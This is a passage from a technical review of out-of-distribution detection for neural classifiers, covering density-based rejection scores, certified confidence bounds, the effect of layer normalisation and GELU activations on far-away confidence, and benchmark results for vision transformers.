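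### Density models on the embedding

One way to avoid the problem with pixels is to measure familiarity in the embedding. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* describes two methods that do this after ordinary training and without OOD examples.

The first, by Lee and colleagues, fits a Gaussian to the training embeddings of each class. All classes share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and class $k$ has its own mean $\mu_k$. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

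$$D(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_k)},$$

which measures each deviation relative to how much the training embeddings vary in that direction. The classifier rejects when $D$ is above a threshold. The second method, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), by Mukhoti and colleagues, fits a mixture of Gaussians and rejects when the density of the embedding is low.

When an input moves far along a ray, a ReLU network's embedding becomes $u\alpha+c$ for fixed vectors $u$ and $c$. Then $D^2$ grows like $(u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u)\,\alpha^2$, and the logarithm of DDU's density falls at a similar rate. Both methods therefore reject inputs that are far enough away, provided at least one embedding value keeps changing. PreLoad and ProoD need the same condition. Without it, the density stays the same however far the input moves, and it may be high.

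PreLoad's extra logit is also a weighted squared distance, but measured from the origin instead of from a class mean. It has to exceed the other logits, whereas $D$ only has to exceed a fixed threshold. In the one-input network with classes $A$, $B$ and $C$, suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2 and each has the label that the network gives it. The Mahalanobis distance is at most 3.3 on the training data, but 30 at $x=5$ and about 9,300 at $x=1{,}000$. A threshold of 3.4 accepts every training input and rejects everything beyond about 2.1 in either direction. In the earlier example, the PreLoad logit became the largest only at 21.

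DDU is the density model in the comparison by Rashid and colleagues. It accepted none of the far-away inputs on any of the five datasets, but its average FPR95 on ordinary OOD images for CIFAR-10 was 38.0%. Scaling noise by 10,000 moves its embedding far from those of the training data, so even a crude density model can detect it. An unfamiliar photograph, however, has pixel values in the normal range, and the network has only learned features that separate its own ten classes. If dogs and cats get almost the same embedding, as in the experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, they also get almost the same density, and a better density model wouldn't help.

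DDU's 38.0% is still better than plain confidence, which also used no OOD images in training. But on MNIST, DDU did much worse than plain confidence.

A density can also control the prediction itself. The Natural Posterior Network, which Cheng, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *PRESCRIBE*, adapted to predict how cells respond when a gene is altered, treats the density of the embedding as an amount of evidence $n$. It combines the network's output $\chi$ with a prior guess $\chi_0$ that carries evidence $n_0$:

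$$\frac{n_0\,\chi_0 + n\,\chi}{n_0+n}.$$

Where the density is close to zero, the prediction falls back on the prior. In PRESCRIBE, the prior is usually the state of an unaltered cell, and in a classifier it could be equal probabilities for all classes. The evidential networks that Grefsrud and colleagues tested computed their evidence from the logits, so it could grow without limit far from the data. Cheng and colleagues report that evidence based on density provably tends to zero there. Combining this evidence with the spread of the predicted outcomes and filtering out the least reliable predictions improved accuracy by more than 3% over comparable methods.

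### Two densities in one model

In 2020, Meinke and Hein built the likelihood ratio directly into the class probabilities. Their model has one Gaussian mixture for familiar inputs and another for OOD inputs, both fitted to the inputs themselves instead of the embedding. If an OOD input is equally likely to receive any label, the laws of probability give

$$P(k\mid x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,p_k(x) + \pi\,p_O(x)\,\frac1K}{(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)+\pi\,p_O(x)},$$

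where $p_k$ is the network's softmax probability. This is an average of the network's answer and equal probabilities, weighted by how likely the input is to be familiar. In the example with the wide OOD distribution, the highest probability at $x=3$ drops slightly, from 0.91 to 0.87. At $x=10$ it drops from almost 1 to one third, the minimum for three classes.

With round Gaussians, the ratio $g$ grows without limit in every direction if the widest component of the OOD mixture is wider than every component of the familiar mixture. Confidence then tends to $1/K$ however steep the network's logits are. Because the densities use the raw input, the result doesn't depend on whether hidden units are on or off.

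The model can also certify an upper limit on confidence for every input in a ball around an image. Within the ball, a round Gaussian is highest at the point nearest its centre and lowest at the farthest. These two values give an upper limit on $p_I$ and a lower limit on $p_O$, which together limit the confidence. However, the model needs densities for raw images, and Rashid and colleagues consider estimating these harder than the classification itself. A Gaussian mixture over pixels can recognise scaled noise, but it gives little information about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog.

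ProoD uses the same average but replaces the two densities with the output $p_{\text{in}}$ of its second network. The ratio $(1-p_{\text{in}})/p_{\text{in}}$ then estimates $\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g$. Because the network's last-layer weights are negative, this ratio grows far from the data as long as some unit in the last hidden layer keeps growing.

To certify an image against small changes, ProoD passes intervals through this network instead of single numbers. Suppose two pixel values are 0.5 and 0.2, an attacker can change each by 0.01, and a unit weights them by 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 0.8, and after any attack it lies between 0.77 and 0.83. Carrying such intervals through every layer gives an upper limit on $p_{\text{in}}$ and therefore on the final confidence. This limit is often loose because it is calculated as if all units could reach their worst values at once, which no single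 change to the image can cause. That helps explain why the guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-100 photographs was only 0.461.

### High density for the wrong inputs

Hein and colleagues considered adding a generative model, which learns the density of the inputs, but judged it less promising than training on noise. They cite reports that such models can assign high density to images unlike their training data.

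Part of the reason is that in many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from almost all samples. Suppose the 3,072 pixel values, after rescaling, follow independent standard normal distributions. A typical image then lies about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ units from the average image. The density is higher at the average image than at a typical image by a factor of $e^{1536}$, or about $10^{667}$. A plain grey picture would therefore score as more familiar than every training image, even though this distribution would almost never produce one.

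The optimal rule partly answers this because it compares two densities. A threshold on $p_I$ alone gives the same decisions as a threshold on $g$ if OOD inputs are equally common everywhere. If blank images are a real risk and the OOD model includes them, $g$ can be large for a grey picture even though $p_I$ is high. A wide Gaussian for the OOD inputs wouldn't be enough, because it gives the grey picture a much lower density than the familiar model does. Unlike a density, the ratio also stays the same when the units or coordinates of the inputs change.

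The objection does not affect the guarantee for far-away inputs, because a Gaussian mixture's density tends to zero in every direction, however it behaves near the average image. But a density model may still score ordinary unfamiliar images as familiar.

### Far away is not the same as wrong

A test of familiarity also rejects inputs that a good model could answer. *Exactness at Inference*, by Rocha and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the scores appear to rank the inputs backwards. The task is to predict the value of $\sin(x^2+y^2)$. The 1,200 training points lie between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the queries lie between 2.2 and 4 units away.

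A search over simple formulas recovered the exact function from the training data. The sine repeats every $2\pi$, so some distant points are equivalent to points inside the training range, where $x^2+y^2$ runs from 1 to 4.84. At 3 units from the origin, $x^2+y^2=9$, which is equivalent to $9-2\pi\approx2.72$ and so falls within that range. At 2.5 units the sum is 6.25, which has no equivalent there. The training data and the formula determine the answers to 56.3% of the queries, and the formula's error on these was about $10^{-16}$.

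The settled queries were on average farther from the training data than the others, with a distance of 1.16 to the nearest training point compared with 0.82. Six neural networks also disagreed more about them, by 0.78 compared with 0.57. By both scores, the settled queries therefore looked more uncertain than the others. The scores separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.67, but in the wrong direction.

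Rocha and colleagues call these false abstentions, but they are false only for a user who has the formula. The six networks had an average error of 4.43 on the settled queries and 4.21 on the others, for a target that stays between −1 and 1. A reject option guards against errors by the model in use, so here it would have been right to reject both groups. The formula also assumes that the wave repeats, which the data can't show because the training range covers only 0.61 of a period.

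A second experiment in the paper gives better evidence against judging familiarity by distance from the training data. The target depends only on an input's distance from the origin, and the networks receive only that distance, so the angle can't affect them. Their error was 0.049 on familiar data and 0.046 at angles missing from the training set. A detector that compared raw coordinates could reject many of these points for no benefit. Measuring familiarity in the features the network uses would avoid this, because a new angle doesn't change them. Unseen distances from the origin do change the features, and there the error was 4.88.

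The two experiments suggest that a large distance from the training data indicates that nobody has tested the model on similar inputs, and that rejecting inputs by distance lowers coverage. Distance doesn't help detect errors on familiar inputs, such as a mole that looks like a melanoma, so the optimal rule keeps the chance of error as a separate term.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake together

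FPR95 and AUROC ignore wrong answers on familiar inputs, so Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose two measures that count both these errors and failures to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their classifier accepts an input only if a familiarity score and a correctness score each pass a threshold.

The first measure, DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring), combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified, and recall is the share of familiar inputs that are accepted and correctly classified. Suppose a classifier gets 100 familiar and 50 OOD images. It accepts 80 of the familiar ones, classifies 70 of these correctly, and also accepts 20 of the OOD ones. Precision and recall are then both 0.70, and so is their harmonic mean, F1. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. The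 second measure, DS-AURC, is the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each level of coverage, averaged over all levels. Coverage here refers to familiar inputs only, and each accepted OOD input counts as an error.

The table gives the average selective risk for a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-100 and a transformer trained on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour score is based on the distance to the closest training embeddings, and the Gram score is based on whether features occur together as they did in training.

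| Acceptance rule | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 20.3% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis alone | 34.0% | 46.5% | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| Mahalanobis and confidence | 20.2% | 35.5% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Nearest neighbours and confidence | 19.7% | 33.5% | 22.9% | 7.9% |
| Gram and confidence | 20.1% | 31.3% | 24.1% | 9.7% |

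On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance alone does slightly worse than confidence alone, but combining them gives the lowest risk of all the combinations tested. This fits the theory, since the two scores estimate different quantities. On CIFAR-100, the Gram score is the best second score for far-OOD images. For near-OOD images, a version of SIRC paired with confidence is best, at 19.6%, but no second score helps much. All the test images are ordinary, so the results don't apply to inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

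Two scores can't do worse than one on these measures, because a user can set one threshold so low that it rejects nothing. Li and colleagues also choose the best thresholds on the test data. In a more realistic check, they set the thresholds using CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then tested with MNIST digits as the OOD inputs. F1 was 24.4 out of 100 with confidence alone, 24.9 with a familiarity score called ReAct, and 26.0 with both. Thresholds chosen on the test data would have given 27.2, 30.3 and 31.9. Most of the apparent gain from the second score therefore depended on knowing the OOD images in advance.

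The pair of thresholds also differs from the optimal rule, which adds the two quantities. With a limit of 0.3 on the sum, the optimal rule rejects an input that scores 0.25 for risk of error and 0.20 for unfamiliarity, whereas separate limits of 0.3 would accept it.

In several of their tests, the training method had a larger effect than the second score. Their recipe, SURE+, trains on blended and distorted images, favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect, and averages the weights during training. On CIFAR-100 with confidence alone, it raised DS-F1 from 67.4 to 70.7 for near-OOD images and from 57.0 to 61.4 for far-OOD images. Some of this gain comes from better classification, because accuracy also rose from 77.3% to 81.7%. With a larger transformer on ImageNet, SURE+ combined with ReAct had the best DS-F1 on both kinds of OOD image. However, PixMix, an older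 augmentation method, had a slightly lower average risk on near-OOD images when paired with the Mahalanobis distance, at 14.0% compared with 14.5%.

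## Networks with layer normalisation and smooth activations

Hein and colleagues' theorem covers piecewise linear networks. Many current image classifiers, such as vision transformers, are not piecewise linear because they use smooth activation functions and layer normalisation. Layer normalisation keeps the logit gap below a fixed limit however far the input moves, so confidence no longer tends to 1, though it may still settle above the reject threshold.

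### How layer normalisation limits the logit gap

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, write layer normalisation of a vector $z$ with $n$ entries as

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_i,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of this one vector, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns a scale $\gamma_i$ and a shift $\beta_i$ for each entry. Without scales and shifts, and ignoring $\epsilon$, the vector (1, 2, 6) becomes about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The vector (1000, 2000, 6000) becomes exactly the same thing.

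Before scaling and shifting, the squared length of the output is

$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2+\epsilon} = \frac{n\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\epsilon} \le n,$$

so the length is at most $\sqrt n$, or about 27.7 for 768 entries. The scales and shifts raise this limit to $R=\sqrt n\,\max_i|\gamma_i| + \|\beta\|$. If the last layer computes the logits directly from this vector, with weights $w_k$ and constants $b_k$, then for any two classes

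$$|f_k-f_l| \le \|w_k-w_l\|\,R + |b_k-b_l|.$$

The right-hand side contains only trained weights, so the bound is the same for every input. Adding ordinary layers between the normalisation and the output changes the bound but doesn't remove it, because a continuous function of a bounded vector is bounded. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* concludes that networks with layer normalisation do not have arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, which under its definition means only that no class probability tends to 1.

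Batch normalisation instead uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for each feature, taken from the training images. If a feature has a training mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 12 becomes 1 and a value of 1,000,010 becomes 500,000. The output can therefore grow without limit. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) uses a variant of layer normalisation that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This made networks easier to certify against small input changes, with little loss of accuracy, but it also removed the limit on the output's length.

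The logit gap is limited only if every path to the logits passes through a normalisation layer. Transformer blocks have skip connections that add a block's input to its result, so a growing vector can go around the normalisation inside the block. The original transformers normalised both before and after the feed-forward part of each block. Vision transformers normalise before the feed-forward part, as *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) describes, and again after the last block. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) measures the effect of this final layer. Because the final layer also normalises vectors that went around the earlier layers, the limit holds. A classifier built on features from before the final layer may lose the limit.

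### What training data alone can guarantee

The limit $R$ depends on the trained weights, so it could be enormous. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, looked for a limit that depends only on the architecture and the training data. They studied infinitely wide networks with a single output, trained by gradient descent on the squared error until convergence. Such a network behaves like a method based on similarities to the training examples. Its expected output, averaged over random starting weights, is

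$$E[f(x)] = \sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\Theta(x,x_i), \qquad a = \Theta_{\text{train}}^{-1}\,y.$$

The similarity $\Theta(x,x')$, called the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at $x$ and $x'$. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at the other. The matrix $\Theta_{\text{train}}$ contains the similarities between training examples, and $y$ contains their targets.

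The first theorem shows that fully connected networks with ReLU or similar activations and no layer normalisation have an expected output with no upper limit for some finite training sets. The proof uses training inputs with angles below 90 degrees between them. As an input moves away from these training inputs, its similarities to them grow without limit, and in some direction these growing terms do not cancel.

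The second theorem states that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network limits the expected output for every training set. Backpropagation through the layer divides each gradient by $\sigma$, which cancels the growth from the earlier layers, so $\Theta(x,x)$ stays below some constant $C$ at every input. Ziomek and colleagues give the limit as $N\sqrt{CY/\lambda}$, where $Y$ is the largest absolute target and $\lambda$, which must be positive, is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta_{\text{train}}$.

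This formula can't be right for very large targets, because doubling every target doubles the expected output but raises the stated limit by only 41%. The same ingredients give a limit that scales correctly. If $\psi(x)$ is the vector of gradients, so that $\Theta(x,x')=\psi(x)^\top\psi(x')$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|E[f(x)]| \le \|\psi(x)\|\,\sqrt{y^\top\Theta_{\text{train}}^{-1}\,y} \;\le\; Y\sqrt{\frac{CN}{\lambda}}.$$

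The published limit is still valid whenever $Y\le N$, which includes targets of 0 and 1.

Ordinary classifiers don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because they have finite width and usually minimise $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) shows that lengthening the logit vector of a correctly classified example lowers this loss without changing the predicted class. Training therefore keeps lengthening the vector instead of moving it towards a finite target.

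Small finite networks behaved as the theorems predict. Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Without layer normalisation, the predictions continued in a straight line beyond the data. With one normalisation layer in any position, they soon levelled off. In a second test, on a dataset of 45,730 proteins, the researchers trained networks only on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance in a structural measure, compared with 31% for the plain network. On proteins within the training range, the figures were about 60% and 58%. Layer normalisation also helped when networks predicted age from photographs of faces in an ethnic group left out of training. The networks predicted a number in all these tasks, so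 the experiments don't measure confidence.

Ziomek and colleagues also prove a proposition that seems to contradict the fixed limit $R$. Among the weights that minimise the training loss, they show, a network with layer normalisation can have arbitrarily large outputs. A simplified version of their construction starts from one number $z$ and a large constant $M$. Layer normalisation of $(M, z, -z, -M)$, followed by multiplication of the second entry by $M/\sqrt2$, gives

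$$\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+z^2/M^2}}.$$

With $M=1{,}000$, the result is 9.9995 for $z=10$ and 707 for $z=1{,}000$, and it never exceeds 1,000. The layer has almost no effect on inputs much smaller than $M$, so a network can fit its training data as if the layer were not there.

For any one network, $M$ is fixed and the output is bounded. The proposition concerns the largest output over all inputs and all loss-minimising weights, so $M$ can grow as well. It rules out a single limit for every network that fits the data, which is why Ziomek and colleagues have to use the training process to derive one. Someone with a trained network can calculate a limit for that network from its weights.

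### A bounded gap can still pass the threshold

None of these papers works out how bounded logits affect a reject option. With two classes, a logit gap of 7 gives a confidence of 99.9%. With 1,000 classes, a gap of 9.1 between the top two logits guarantees a confidence of at least 90%. Even without learned scaling, layer normalisation over 768 entries allows a gap of up to 27.7 between two classes whose weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1.

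The confidence far from the data follows from a short calculation. Suppose a ReLU network normalises its embedding just before the last layer. Far enough along a ray, the embedding is $u\alpha+c$ for fixed vectors $u$ and $c$. If the entries of $u$ are not all equal, then before scaling and shifting

$$\frac{(u_i-\bar u)\,\alpha + (c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(u\alpha+c)+\epsilon}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{u_i-\bar u}{\sigma(u)},$$

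where bars denote means. The distance $\alpha$ cancels and only the direction remains. Every logit settles at a constant, and so does the confidence.

For example, we can normalise $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the one-input network from the ReLU theorem, with a scale of 2 for both. For inputs greater than 1, only $h_1$ is active, and the normalised pair is (2, −2) almost everywhere. The logits of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are then 6, −6 and 1.

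| Input $x$ | Confidence, plain | Logit gap, plain | Confidence, normalised | Logit gap, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.993 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 7 | 0.993 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1,997 | 0.993 | 5 |

The training data lie between −2 and 2. In the plain network, a cap on the logit gap would reject the input at 1,000. In the normalised network, that input has the same logits as the familiar input at 2, so any rule based on logits gives the same result for both. In most networks the change is more gradual, because the embedding's direction keeps shifting until $c$ is negligible compared with $u\alpha$. The direction's distance from its limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

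The maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy also approach constants as the input moves farther away. PreLoad's extra logit and the Mahalanobis distance lose their guarantees for far-away inputs if they use the embedding after normalisation, because that embedding no longer grows.

The missing information is in $\sigma$, which the layer computes and then divides by. In the ReLU network above, $\sigma$ grows in proportion to distance, so a classifier could reject any input whose $\sigma$ exceeds the largest value in training. In a vision transformer, the first normalisation layer usually receives weighted sums of pixel values, so its $\sigma$ would work the same way. Like a cap on the logit gap, this test would reject extreme inputs but not ordinary unfamiliar photographs.

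Confidence can also settle at a low value. If the normalised embedding pointed in a random direction, the difference between two logits would typically be about $\|w_k-w_l\|$, or 1 in the example with 768 entries, far below the limit of 27.7. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a related mechanism in the language model GPT-2, where some units, called confidence neurons, add large values in directions that hardly affect the logits. Layer normalisation then shrinks everything else, which lowers confidence. In versions of the model without layer normalisation, switching off the top three confidence neurons had almost no effect on the loss.

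*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* reports experiments, including some on networks with layer normalisation, in which predictions drifted towards the best guess possible without seeing the input. However, layer normalisation does not guarantee this drift. In Ziomek and colleagues' theory, if layer normalisation directly follows the first layer, the similarity between two inputs depends only on a version of the cosine of the angle between them. As an input moves away in a given direction, its similarity to each training example approaches a constant, whereas a Gaussian similarity would approach zero. The expected prediction therefore approaches a value that depends on the direction, with no tendency to return to equal probabilities.

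### GELU and other smooth activations

Transformers usually replace $\max(0,t)$ with a smooth function such as GELU, which is $t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A GELU network has no linear regions, so the proof for ReLU networks doesn't apply to it directly. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU.

For networks without layer normalisation, a comparison that is not in their paper extends much of the ReLU result to smooth activations. GELU never differs from $\max(0,t)$ by more than 0.17. If we replace every GELU unit with a ReLU unit and keep the weights, each first-layer output changes by at most 0.17. The next layer's weighted sums then change by a limited amount, its units add at most another 0.17, and so on up to the logits. The logits of the two networks therefore differ by at most some constant $B$ at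 every input, and the difference between any two logits changes by at most $2B$. If the ReLU network meets the theorem's condition, the gap between its winning logit and the others grows without limit in almost every direction. The same is then true of the GELU network, so its confidence tends to 1. The argument also works for Swish, $t/(1+e^{-t})$, which stays within 0.28 of $\max(0,t)$. It also applies when only one feature grows, as in Ulmer and Cinà's results.

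In the one-input network, GELU lowers the confidence at $x=2$ from 0.71 to 0.63, but at $x=5$ the confidence is 0.999 with either function.

*Exactness at Inference* reports a measurement on a related task. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens towards zero on the other, so one might expect a network of them to do the same. But hidden units can have input weights of either sign, and in the simplest case

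$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)+\mathrm{GELU}(-x) = x\,\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2),$$

where erf is the error function. This sum grows like $|x|$ on both sides. A network with 64 GELU units, trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. Its output was about 1,100 at $x=200$ and 1,180 at $x=-200$. Across widths from 4 to 128, 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. In the remaining one all the input weights were positive, so every unit switched off on the left and the output settled at a constant.

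Bounded activations such as the sigmoid also limit the output, as layer normalisation does, but the output can still settle well outside the range of the training targets. A sigmoid network trained on the same task levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although no training target was above 9.

### Vision transformers on ordinary unfamiliar images

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 public classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The FPR95 of plain confidence, averaged over five OOD collections, ranged from 27.0% to 72.0%, with a mean of 52.7%. The best model, a large transformer with 90.1% accuracy on ImageNet, still accepted more than a quarter of the OOD images. The worst was a ResNet-50, a ReLU network with batch normalisation.

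Many of the models first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection. This table separates its effect from that of the architecture, using five designs with layer normalisation and GELU:

| Model | FPR95, ImageNet only | FPR95, ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, base size | 64.3% | 46.5% |
| SwinV2, base size | 62.4% | 43.4% |
| ConvNeXt, base size | 61.4% | 41.7% |
| DeiT3, base size | 59.7% | 55.9% |
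| DeiT3, small size | 56.9% | 60.5% |

The extra data lowered FPR95 by almost 20 percentage points in three of the five designs. With ImageNet alone, all five beat the ordinary ResNet-50, but a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method that pulls images of the same class together had an FPR95 of 54.0%. Layer normalisation is therefore neither necessary for these results nor enough to make a confidence threshold reliable.

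Training can greatly affect OOD detection even when the architecture stays the same. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different recipes, using 21 detection scores and eight OOD datasets. OOD detection improved with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.2%, then got slightly worse as newer recipes raised accuracy further. Comparing public transformers with public ResNets therefore mixes the effects of training with those of architecture.

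Rounding the weights and intermediate values to save memory can also make the confidence score worse at detecting OOD inputs. In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) tested small ViT, DeiT and DeiT3 models at several levels of numerical precision. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve with OOD images as the class to find (higher is better). Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers reduced this area by 15.0 percentage points for ViT and 19.2 for DeiT3 when the models were pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, and by 9.5 and 12.0 points when they were trained only on ImageNet. For DeiT3, the ImageNet-only version was better even at full precision, which agrees with Müller and Hein's result for the small model.

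Pretraining also makes it harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar to a model. One of Kuang and Wong's test sets, ImageNet-O, consists of images from the larger collection used for pretraining, so the pretrained models had already seen them.

Müller and Hein's main proposal is to normalise each embedding to unit length before computing the Mahalanobis distance, which lowered the average FPR95 over the 44 models from 42.5% to 34.9%. Embedding lengths vary in these models even though they use layer normalisation, because learned scales and averaging over patches can change the length after that step. In many models, short embeddings got small distances whether or not the image was familiar. When Müller and Hein halved the length of the embeddings of OOD images in one model, the classifier accepted all of those images.

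Simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones, often have short embeddings. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of these images and counted a failure when the classifier accepted at least 10% of the images of one kind. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds for three of the models, and the normalised version failed on none. Discarding the embedding's length therefore helped for inputs within the pixel range. For inputs that move away without limit, the distance score levels off at a constant, as it does with layer normalisation, and this constant may be low enough for the classifier to accept the input.
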